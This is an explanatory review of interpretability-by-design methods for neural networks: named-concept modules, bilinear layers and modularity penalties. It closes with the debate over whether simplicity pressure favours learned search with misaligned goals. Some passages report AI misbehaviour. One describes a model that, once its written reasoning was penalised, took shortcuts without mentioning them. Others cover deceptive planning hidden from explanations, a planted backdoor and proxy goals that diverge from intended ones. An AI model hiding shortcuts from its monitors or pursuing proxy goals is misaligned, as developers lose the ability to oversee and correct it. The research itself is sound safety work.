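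The names may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's explanation would show the correct number of points this concept added, but a reader would misunderstand what the concept stood for. To test the names, the researchers showed people the words most associated with each concept. People judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, they also rated the automatic labels higher than names other people had written, at 3.98 versus 3.50 out of 5. This is good evidence that most of the labels describe something real in the text. A language model rated how well each label matches the words promoted by its vector inside the model, and the average was 3.8 out of 5.

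Training also penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts, because information about a named concept could otherwise sit in an unnamed part. Measured overlap fell to 1.55 late in training but rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions, and the researchers are not sure why.

The biggest gap is that the explanation doesn't cover how the layers before the module, in an otherwise ordinary transformer, arrive at the concepts. It covers only the step from concepts to words. If the model planned to mislead someone, the planning could happen in those earlier layers, and only its effect on the next few words would appear as concepts. Madsen and colleagues state that they offer guarantees about particular questions and do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

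### What the named concepts cost

The fairest test of how much the concept module reduces capability compares models that differ only in that module. The researchers trained such models over a roughly thousandfold range of computation, and concluded that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale. In their fits, the loss of the concept models fell faster as computation increased. They think this is partly an artefact, because the list of concepts is the same size in every model. The module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's weights and about 4% of Steerling-8B's, so it handicaps small models most. These results are reasonable evidence that the reduction in capability doesn't grow with scale over this range, but they are less informative about its size at 8 billion weights.

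At that size, Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They say it comes within about 10% of those models on average, which is roughly right for the version without instruction training. That version averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the six other models average 57.8%. It beats two older models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but is almost 16 points behind the best, OLMo 2 7B. The gap is wider among versions that can follow instructions. There, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five others. Differences in computation and training data may explain much of these gaps, so neither gap measures how much the concept module reduces performance.

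### When a penalty moves complexity

In both SoLU and Steerling-8B, a stricter design reduced capability, so the researchers kept a less readable channel to preserve it. This channel was the small activations that layer normalisation restored in SoLU, and the residual in Steerling-8B. Removing the residual from smaller trial models forced every prediction through the concepts, but performance dropped so much that the researchers kept the residual.

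This is a general problem with simplicity pressures. A model still needs many concepts to predict text well when training penalizes one visible form of complexity. Training also still rewards accurate predictions, so the model will tend to use any form of complexity that the penalty doesn't cover. Sparse attention has a similar weakness, since information can still travel between two tokens through a third when direct links are limited.

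One way to check whether complexity has moved elsewhere is to remove the component suspected of carrying it and measure how much worse the model performs. SoLU models performed much worse without the extra normalisation, so the hidden channel it provided seems to have been important. This evidence is rough, because layer normalisation can also help training for unrelated reasons. The limit of eight active neurons does better, and its drawback, a layer with eight times as many neurons, is easy to see.

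Displacement can also happen in what a model writes. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop therefore did not show that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, though a developer who checked only the reasoning could have concluded that it was. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

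Google's penalty targeted signs of a particular behaviour, so training favoured taking shortcuts without mentioning them. A limit on active neurons instead targets complexity, whatever the neurons represent. A neuron for taking shortcuts counts as one of the eight allowed, just as a neuron for the weather does, so the limit gives the model no special incentive to hide the shortcuts. It could still hide a rare but dangerous concept by accident. The two cases would become much more alike if developers found a readable neuron for deception and then trained the model to keep it inactive.

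## What can be read directly from the weights of a bilinear layer?

People may know what every neuron in a layer responds to without knowing how the weights produce those responses. In an ordinary MLP block, the activation function makes this hard to work out. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1. If x₂ is 5, the same change does nothing, because x₁ − x₂ is still negative. The weight on x₁ is 1 in both cases, so the weight alone doesn't determine the effect. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, the effect of each one can depend on all the others, so researchers run the model on data to see which combinations occur. What they learn may not hold for inputs unlike that data.

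A bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input, has no activation function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so (2, 3) ⊙ (4, 5) is (8, 15). A further matrix turns the resulting neuron values into the layer's output. Llama and many other open models use a similar layer called SwiGLU, which passes one of the two factors through a smooth activation function before multiplying. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using layers without that function because they are easier to analyse. In these layers, the effect of one input still depends on the others, but only in pairs, so a table with one number for each pair completely describes the layer's effect on an output.

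### Splitting a layer into patterns

To read the weights, a researcher first chooses an output, such as an image classifier's score for the digit 5. Each neuron has its own table of pairs. Adding these tables together, weighted by each neuron's effect on the chosen output, gives a single matrix Q, and the output is a *quadratic form*:

output = Σ_ij Q_ij · x_i · x_j

Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, one can divide each pair's coefficient equally between its two places in the table. This makes Q symmetric without changing the output. Every symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions called *eigenvectors*, each with a number called its *eigenvalue*, which gives:

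output = Σ_k λ_k · (e_k · x)²

Each eigenvector e_k is a pattern, and e_k · x measures how strongly the input x matches it. The eigenvalue λ_k determines how much a match raises or lowers the output. The patterns don't interact, so a person can study them one at a time. The formula is exact and requires no data.

Consider a neuron that computes x₁ · x₂. Its symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are +½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Once the eigenvectors have length 1, the formula becomes:

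x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The layer therefore multiplies two numbers by squaring half their sum and subtracting the square of half their difference. For 3 and 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. For 3 and −1, it gives 1 − 4 = −3. If either input is 0, the two terms cancel, so the output is nonzero only when both inputs are, much like a logical AND. Because of the squares, a pattern and its negative have the same effect.

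### What the patterns look like in images

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first tried this on small networks with one bilinear layer, which classified handwritten digits or clothing, and converted the eigenvectors back into images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive but mostly detect signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing network, many eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

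Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are far from zero. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that keeping just 10 eigenvectors per digit in a similar network reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. Networks trained from different random starting points had similar leading eigenvectors.

Pearce and colleagues also applied the method to a puzzle with a known answer, in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. The method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network, so the researchers trained a bilinear one on the same task. It had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was the image of the 1. The puzzle suits the method unusually well, because the layer squares how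 closely an input matches an eigenvector, which gives a pattern and its negative the same score.

An attack gave better evidence that the network uses these patterns. The researchers computed a faint mask from the weights alone, and adding it to images of other digits made the network misread them as a 3. Randomly rearranged versions of the mask were less effective.

### Clean patterns need help from training

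The decomposition works on any bilinear layer, but the resulting patterns aren't always readable. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained the same digit network with and without two kinds of regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They used weight decay and random noise added to the input of every layer.

Without noise or weight decay, the network was 98.05% accurate, but its eigenvectors were speckled and had large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely lit. Noise removed the edge values and raised accuracy to 98.34%. Weight decay cleaned up the patterns further but lowered accuracy, so a network with both was about as accurate as one with neither. The bilinear design made this analysis possible, but two networks with the same architecture and about the same accuracy can still differ greatly in how readable they are, depending on regularisation.

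Pearce and colleagues later found that weight decay and noise simplify different things. Weight decay shrinks the many small eigenvalues, leaving fewer patterns to examine, but barely changes the patterns themselves. Noise concentrates each pattern on fewer pixels but increases the number of important patterns. (They report a decrease in the main text, but the measurements in their appendix show an increase.) Getting patterns that are both few and clean may require both kinds of regularisation.

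Reading the weights also exposed a flaw in a network trained without noise. The researchers saw suspicious values near the edges of the image and used them to design a mask by hand. The mask caused misclassifications even though it changed only pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of images.

### A negation circuit in a language model

Unlike the outputs of an image classifier, the outputs of an MLP block in the middle of a language model have no obvious meanings, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions in the blocks' inputs and outputs. Training an autoencoder requires data, so the method is less independent of data in deep models.

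One example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million weights, trained on simple stories. One of its output features becomes active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The feature's matrix has large entries for pairs that combine a negation with a feature that favours negative words. Neither has much effect alone. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors work like the sum and difference in the example of x₁ · x₂. A feature for negative sentiment activates both eigenvectors equally, so their effects cancel. If a negation is also present, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue has the larger effect, and the model shifts from words like "bad" to words like "good". When the output feature was active, predictions from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual activity.

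The researchers picked this circuit because it was clear, but they also measured many other features, in this model and in two larger ones with 162 million and 335 million weights. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. This is surprisingly good for so few eigenvectors, though a correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained.

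The result also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. In the largest model, training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the model's activity fell by only about 10%. A layer can therefore look simple or complicated depending on which directions researchers choose to explain.

### The cost of removing the activation function

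Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of MLP block in language models with about 30 million weights. ReGLU is like SwiGLU but uses ReLU. The table shows the final loss.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model, but each training step took longer, so the advantage disappeared when both had the same training time. Faster software for SwiGLU could restore that advantage. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU in some settings, and proposes an activation function meant to close the gap while keeping the weights readable. However, the split into eigenvectors would presumably no longer be exact with an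 activation function in the layer.

Developers may be able to convert an existing model to a bilinear one instead of training one from scratch. SwiGLU's activation function is x · σ(βx), where σ is the logistic function and β is usually 1. When β is 0, σ(βx) is always ½, so the activation function becomes x/2, which is linear, and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same training but kept its activation function. TinyLlama's original training had used 3 trillion tokens, so the conversion added little training.

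Conversion changes only the MLP blocks and is less useful for explaining the original model. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that it may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it.

### Extending the algebra to attention

The softmax in ordinary attention also blocks this kind of analysis. Bilinear attention replaces it with the product of two scores, each with its own queries and keys:

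output_i = Σ_j (q_i · k_j)(q′_i · k′_j) · v_j

Each of the two scores multiplies two token vectors, and the value brings in a fifth, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. Models built only from bilinear attention and bilinear MLP blocks are a kind of *tensor network*, named after the tensors, or tables of numbers with several dimensions, that describe them.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four models with about 500 million weights each, using ordinary or bilinear versions of the attention and MLP blocks. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, and nearly all of that increase came from the attention. The comparison is rough because bilinear attention added about 10% more weights, and the calculation ignored that ordinary attention ran much faster with specialised software. Riggs estimates that bilinear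 attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention. It did much worse in models about the size of the smallest GPT-2, perhaps because their training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention.

Bilinear attention may need less computation on long texts. Without a softmax, a program can reorder the multiplications so that the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. By Riggs's formula, this saves computation on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens if each head has 128 channels. But the range of attention patterns each head can produce is narrower.

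### Comparing whole networks by their weights

The algebra also makes it possible to test, without running two networks, whether they compute the same function. Suppose one neuron has the weights W = (1, 0) and V = (0, 1), and another has them swapped. Both neurons compute x₁x₂, but comparing their weights entry by entry gives a similarity of 0. Comparing their symmetric matrices gives a similarity of 1, because the matrices are identical.

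*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extended this comparison to deep tensor networks. The method works through the layers one at a time, without writing out the full polynomial. A score of 1 guarantees that the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

The researchers tested their method on a one-layer network that read digits in photographs of house numbers. Partway through training, they added a backdoor, so that a small black diamond in the corner of an image made the network answer 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They measured how clearly each method separated the versions of the network saved before the backdoor was added from those saved after it. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a separation of 0.09. Their method gave 0.24, and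 0.43 when they looked only at the weights responsible for the digit 9.

Reading the weights was useful here because the change barely showed up in ordinary tests. But the method required clean versions of the same network for comparison, which a developer with only the finished network would not have. Even with them, it identified the affected digit but not the diamond. The score also equals an average over random inputs that look nothing like photographs or text, so a difference it detects may never matter in practice.

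The same researchers applied the measure to a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLP blocks and 2.9 million weights. The measure showed distinct stages of training more clearly than other measures did, but the experiment did not explain how the model produced any particular answer.

### High-degree polynomials and normalisation

Each bilinear MLP block can double the degree of the polynomial, and each bilinear attention block can multiply it by five. A model with 12 of each could have a degree of 10¹², so nobody could write the polynomial out.

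Splitting every layer into eigenvectors has a similar problem. In a two-layer digit network, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg treated each eigenvector of the second layer as an output of the first and split the first layer again. At a width of 300, this gives up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and a third layer would raise the maximum to 27 million. Each digit usually had only two prominent second-layer eigenvectors, but they doubt that the full procedure would be useful for large models.

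A more selective approach is to find the directions in each layer that matter most to the final output. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* with χ-nets, deep stacks of bilinear layers that can be trained like ordinary networks and analysed as tensor networks. In *Introducing χ-nets* (2025), they report that this approach reveals simple structure much better than analysing each layer separately, and that the resulting eigenvectors resemble typical digits.

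Normalisation causes a different problem, because its division step isn't a polynomial operation. Small image classifiers can do without it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues kept their language model within the algebra by dividing the whole text's activity by one number, computed from the first token. Riggs says one common form of normalisation can be fitted into a tensor network, but the 500-million-weight models also normalised their queries and keys, and that step can't be fitted in.

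Another option is to hold the divisors fixed at their values for a particular input. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, did this in a transformer with 1.53 million weights that judges whether one sentence follows from another. This gave them a polynomial of degree 200, which they used to calculate each word's contribution to the answer. The contributions add up exactly only while the divisors are fixed, and deleting a word changes the divisors.

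The contributions, though exact, were also not the best guide to which words mattered. Deleting the word with the largest contribution changed the answer in 44% of cases, compared with 43% for a much simpler estimate based on how sensitive the answer is to each word. Deleting each word in turn and checking the effect on the answer worked better than either.

### A layer that can be analysed need not be simple

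*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes how faithful an explanation is from how complex it is. The eigenvectors of a single bilinear layer explain it faithfully, because the decomposition computes exactly what the layer does, but the explanation can still be complex. A layer with random weights also splits exactly into eigenvectors, but hundreds of them may matter and none need mean anything. In a layer with 512 inputs, each output can depend on more than 131,000 pairs of inputs. Trained layers seem to need far fewer patterns than this allows. Researchers have observed this in small models, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

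A single eigenvector can also mix several meanings. In a one-layer language model, the strongest positive eigenvector for the word "swim" responded to the phrase "love to", which any verb could follow, and to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" can begin "swimsuit". The eigenvectors for one output must be perpendicular, but recognisable concepts may not be, so one concept can be split across several eigenvectors. Bilinear layers also lack the limit on active neurons that sparse activations impose to discourage superposition.

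Ordinary attention heads show that having an exact formula for a computation does not guarantee understanding it. A head's query-key score is bilinear in the two tokens, so researchers have been able to read that part of the weights since transformers were introduced. Yet O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, still calls the relationship between these forms and the way models process language "poorly understood". Fully bilinear models extend the same access to the rest of the network, but their developers have not yet interpreted one even as large as the smallest GPT-2.

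## Does a penalty for modularity produce modules that mean something?

A large model has too many neurons and weights for anyone to read one by one, even if each is simple. People could understand the model more easily if it were divided into a few dozen modules that they could study separately. Each module would need few connections to the others, which researchers call *structural* modularity, and a recognisable job of its own, which they call *functional* modularity. A training penalty can discourage connections between groups of neurons, but nobody knows how to write a penalty for lacking a recognisable job. Researchers who train for modularity mostly hope that groups with few connections between them will do different things.

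### Measuring how cleanly a network divides

To measure structural modularity, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers if the weight between them is not zero. The strength of the line is the weight's absolute value. For any division of the neurons into groups X₁, X₂ and so on, the *normalised cut*, or n-cut, is:

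n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave group X_i. vol(X_i) is the strength of all the lines at each neuron in the group, added up over the group, so a line inside the group counts twice, once at each end. A low n-cut means that the network divides cleanly into these groups.

Suppose neurons a and b both feed neurons c and d. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 0.9, and the weights from a to d and from b to c are 0.1. If a and c form one group and b and d the other, connections with a total strength of 0.2 leave each group, and each group's volume is 2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Pairing a with d and b with c instead gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If all four weights were 0.5, both divisions would give 1. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses a boundary, which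 is 10% for the best division here.

Real networks have too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use a standard algorithm that finds a good one. They also compare each network with copies in which they have shuffled the weights within each layer. A few large weights among many small ones can make any network easier to divide, but the copies have the same weights in each layer as the original. If the trained network divides more cleanly than its copies, training must have arranged the weights in groups to some extent.

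### Clusters in ordinary networks

Small image classifiers often pass this test without any penalty for modularity. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, trained ten networks on each of three datasets and pruned 90% of their weights. All ten networks trained on images of clothing divided more cleanly than all 320 of their shuffled copies. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

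But the differences were small. With four groups, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled copies, so about half of the connection strength still ran between groups. The paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

One of its experiments also gives a reason to doubt that clusters correspond to meaningful parts of a task. Networks that memorised 3,000 images of random noise with random labels became about as clusterable as the clothing classifiers. Random noise has no natural parts for different modules to handle, so clusters can apparently form without such parts.

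Filan and colleagues then tried to make networks more modular. Gradient descent can't reduce the n-cut directly, because neurons move between groups in jumps. So they used the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network's graph, which are low when the network divides easily and change smoothly with the weights. They added these eigenvalues to the loss of small networks that classify images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

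| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

They conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but the table supports this only in part. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but the penalised networks divided less cleanly than their shuffled copies. The penalty had probably made the weights more uneven without sorting them into groups. With pruning, the arrangement of the weights did make the networks easier to divide, but accuracy was almost four points lower than in pruned networks without the penalty.

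A method that takes less compute is to assign neurons to random groups and weaken the connections between groups before training. This made simple networks more clusterable with no loss of accuracy. It was much less effective in convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time.

### Making long connections expensive

In a brain, a long connection uses more energy and space than a short one. The neurons in a layer of an artificial network have no positions, so one can reorder them without changing anything. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suspected that this is why brains are more modular. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position and adds a penalty for connections based on their length:

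penalty = λ Σ d_ij · |w_ij|

Here w_ij is the weight between two neurons and d_ij is the distance between them. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty at a distance of 1 and 2 at a distance of 4. If every distance were the same, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Gradient descent can shrink the weight on a long connection but can't move the two neurons closer together. So every few hundred steps the program also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer if that lowers the penalty, which doesn't change what the network computes.

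The results are easy to see in a drawing of the network. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas that shared no inputs, it separated into two unconnected halves, one for each formula. Another network learned to combine reorderings of four objects. One of its neurons was positive for reorderings that take an even number of swaps and negative for those that take an odd number, a distinction mathematicians also use. Performance fell by different amounts on different tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, while the error on one formula rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

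The modules did not always have separate jobs, though. One network learned addition on a clock with 59 hours, and a drawing of it showed three distinct modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, whereas if each had handled its own share of the sums, the other sums should have stayed intact. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters who reach each answer together. The removal test was needed to show this, because someone who saw only the drawing might reasonably have guessed that the modules did three different things.

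The modules can also depend on chance. Adding noise of about one part in a million to the initial weights left the modules mostly in the same places but noticeably changed how they connected to the output. Different random starting points gave different numbers of modules. Liu and colleagues tested only small problems and say it is unclear whether the method works on larger ones.

### A module for each direction of movement

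The best evidence that a modularity penalty can produce meaningful modules comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) used a similar penalty on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons that controlled agents in tiny grid worlds. In two of these worlds, one flat and one three-dimensional, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third, it had to go to the correct one of two keys.

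Soligo and colleagues automated the search for modules because drawings would be useless for a large network. Their program uses a common algorithm to group neurons that are more strongly connected to each other than chance would predict. It applies the algorithm once to the weights, to capture structure, and once to the correlations between the neurons' activity, to capture function. It then merges neighbouring weight-based groups for as long as this improves a combined score. The score is higher when more of the connection strength stays inside the groups and when the groups match those based on activity.

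The program found one module for each axis of movement. To test a module, the researchers set all its parameters to −50, which effectively disables it. This cut the agent's up and down moves by 95% in the key task, and its forward and backward moves by 83% in the three-dimensional world. The agents in the obstacle worlds succeeded less often, but the share of their moves that ended in failure did not rise, so they could still make sensible decisions with the other modules. Reversing the signs of a module's parameters did more harm, because the agent then moved the wrong way. In the key task, the reversal changed the results of up and down moves from 37 successes per failure to 103 failures per success.

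These tests are much more convincing than a drawing, but the tasks were unusually easy to divide. The networks received the coordinates of each object and chose moves along the same axes, so a person could have predicted the modules. When Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong, they got a single module. Its sparse network was still informative. It had strong connections to the opponent's position because the agent had learned to rely on the opponent following the ball. Other researchers had already found this flaw. Soligo and colleagues fixed it by retraining the agent without the opponent's position, and performance fell only slightly.

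At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds and by 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer on average. The finished networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters, so some of the gain in readability may come from their small size.

### Dividing language models into four groups

A penalty can also enforce groups that researchers choose in advance. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, reported that this gave a CIFAR-10 classifier separate and smaller circuits for different labels. A longer study the next year reached a less encouraging conclusion. In it, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure the clusterability of a weight matrix as:

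C = (sum of w² over connections inside groups) / (sum of w² over all connections)

Training then minimises the prediction loss minus λC. In the example with neurons a, b, c and d, C is 1.62/1.64, or about 0.99. Random weights would give about 0.25 with four equal groups. The researchers cut each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, because choosing better starting groups with an algorithm made no lasting difference.

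The penalty easily produced structural modularity. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. A one-layer transformer became completely modular and still solved addition on a clock perfectly. Its internal representations closely resembled those of an ordinary network, which suggests the penalty changed its wiring but not how it did the addition.

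Circuits also became smaller. The circuit for a label had on average 61% more parameters in ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers than in modular ones. The researchers counted connections between groups as 0.37% of the network's weights, so the difference can't come just from deleting them. Tests on handwritten digits gave similar results. But the circuits came from automated pruning, which can leave out steps that the full model performs. The researchers also did not measure circuit size in language models, because the search required too much computation.

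To find out whether the groups had different jobs, the researchers switched on one group at a time, then switched off one at a time. In the modular CIFAR-10 classifier, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But groups in a classifier trained without the penalty also specialised in particular labels, so this result doesn't show that the penalty caused the specialisation. In a version of Google's Gemma with about a billion weights, trained on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the penalty. The modular version also performed worse.

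The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. With only one group switched on in the fifth layer, the modular model got about 80% of the examples wrong, more than the ordinary model did. For a related test, Golechha and colleagues explain the same measurements in opposite ways. In the main text, they say that usually only one or two of the modular model's groups could handle an example alone, but in an appendix they say that often three could. So we can't tell from that test whether GPT-2's groups specialised.

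Golechha and colleagues conclude that "these modules do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suggest their penalty may work at the wrong level of detail, with the real subtasks larger or smaller than the modules. The modules may also have been less separate than their scores indicated. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they applied the penalty only to the MLP blocks, so attention heads could still mix information from different modules.

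Gemma was the largest model in these experiments, and it is small by current standards. The penalty has not yet divided a useful language model into parts that people can recognise.

### When wiring and function come apart

Experiments on simpler systems help explain why the penalty fell short. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied the number of connections between parts of a hand-designed network and measured specialisation in three ways. All three measures rose as the parts became more separate, so wiring affects function. But the parts had to be almost completely disconnected before specialisation was assured, and a network with fairly high structural modularity could have almost no functional modularity. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites evidence that systems built from parallel modules perform well when the modules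 specialise, but that ordinary training is not enough to make them specialise.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared clusters in the weights of a range of networks with random sets of neurons. It tested how much removing each cluster damaged the network's performance, and whether the neurons in it responded to similar things. The clusters showed signs of specialisation, but this is a lower standard than having one recognisable job. A cluster can be more specialised than a random set of neurons and still do several unrelated things.

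It is also unclear whether a neuron's function should be defined by the inputs it responds to or by its effects on the output. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* grouped neurons both ways and found little agreement between the groups. For example, two neurons might both respond to French text while one affects spelling and the other tone. Whether they belong in the same module depends on what someone wants to explain.

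A network may have modules that no grouping of its neurons can reveal. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that functions that share neurons can still be separate, each using its own direction in the neurons' combined activity. Suppose a network uses one number, x, for grammar and another, y, for topic, and one neuron holds x + y while another holds x − y. Removing either neuron damages both functions, so the network seems to have no modules. But removing only the part of the activity that the two neurons share eliminates x and leaves y intact.

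If many networks are like this, a penalty on connections between neurons could reduce performance to create a division that the network already has in another form. Researchers could instead look for modules by studying how a trained network processes real inputs. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* splits the network's weights into components and groups the ones that tend to matter on the same inputs, even if they are in different layers. The method has recovered known circuits, but only in synthetic models built for the test.

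## Would a preference for simplicity favour good goals or bad ones?

Many different networks can fit the same training data, and a pressure towards simplicity may change which one training produces, as well as making the model easier to read. One network might pursue the goal its developers intended, while another pursues a different goal that led to the same behaviour during training. Most of the debate about which is more likely is theoretical, and most of it concerns how many bits it takes to describe a model's algorithm or goal. That is only one of the kinds of simplicity a developer might impose.

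### From compression to search

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) set out the original worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. They asked when it would produce a network that itself searches through possible actions for one that does well on some objective of its own. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*.

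Pressure to compress is one possible reason. Suppose a network must solve a single maze with 1,000 left-or-right junctions. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, while a program that explores any maze until it finds the exit might take, say, 400. Training that strongly favoured short descriptions would find the general program, even though it had used only one maze. Chess and Go likewise have far too many positions to list a good move for each, but one strategy, searching ahead with the help of rules of thumb, works in all of them.

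Varied training could favour search even without a preference for short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues describe this with a toy model, in which training settles on the amount of search, x, that maximises:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The work that training does in choosing a network can be measured in bits. Training can use all of these bits to tune the network separately for each situation that needs different behaviour, or it can use some of them to build a search procedure that helps in every situation. Suppose training has 1,000 bits to use, and 500 of them would build a procedure that contributes 10 bits in every situation. With 20 situations, tuning alone gives 50 bits for each, while the procedure plus the remaining tuning gives 35. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives 10 and the combination gives 15, so building the search procedure is the better use of the bits.

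A search procedure with the right objective might be harmless, so the worry also depends on which objective training gives it. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that heads for doors and one that heads for red things will behave identically in training, but may behave differently when a door is blue. Many objectives match the intended one only in training, and Hubinger and colleagues expect several of them to be simpler than any that matches it everywhere. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but gave them simpler aims such as eating and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

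Hubinger and colleagues say that explicit biases towards simplicity, such as sparse connections, could favour learned search. They suggest that a penalty on running time would discourage it, because search takes many steps. But if a model learned to search anyway, a time penalty could favour crude substitutes for the intended goal, since these take less computation to pursue.

### Does gradient descent look for short programs?

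The compression argument is much weaker if training doesn't select strongly for short descriptions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) points out that the usual measure of description length ignores running time. A program that tries every possible answer is often the shortest way to solve a problem, but it may take longer than the age of the universe to run. A network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it uses some of that computation to compare candidate answers, it has less left for a better direct method, so a large collection of rules of thumb may beat a short search program.

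The post allows for exceptions such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities for rules of thumb to exploit, so a network may have to search. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that some rules of thumb help with a very wide range of problems, which means general search needs much less computation than trying everything. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. The post uses the word only for methods that evaluate many candidates, while Wentworth includes any general method for solving problems.

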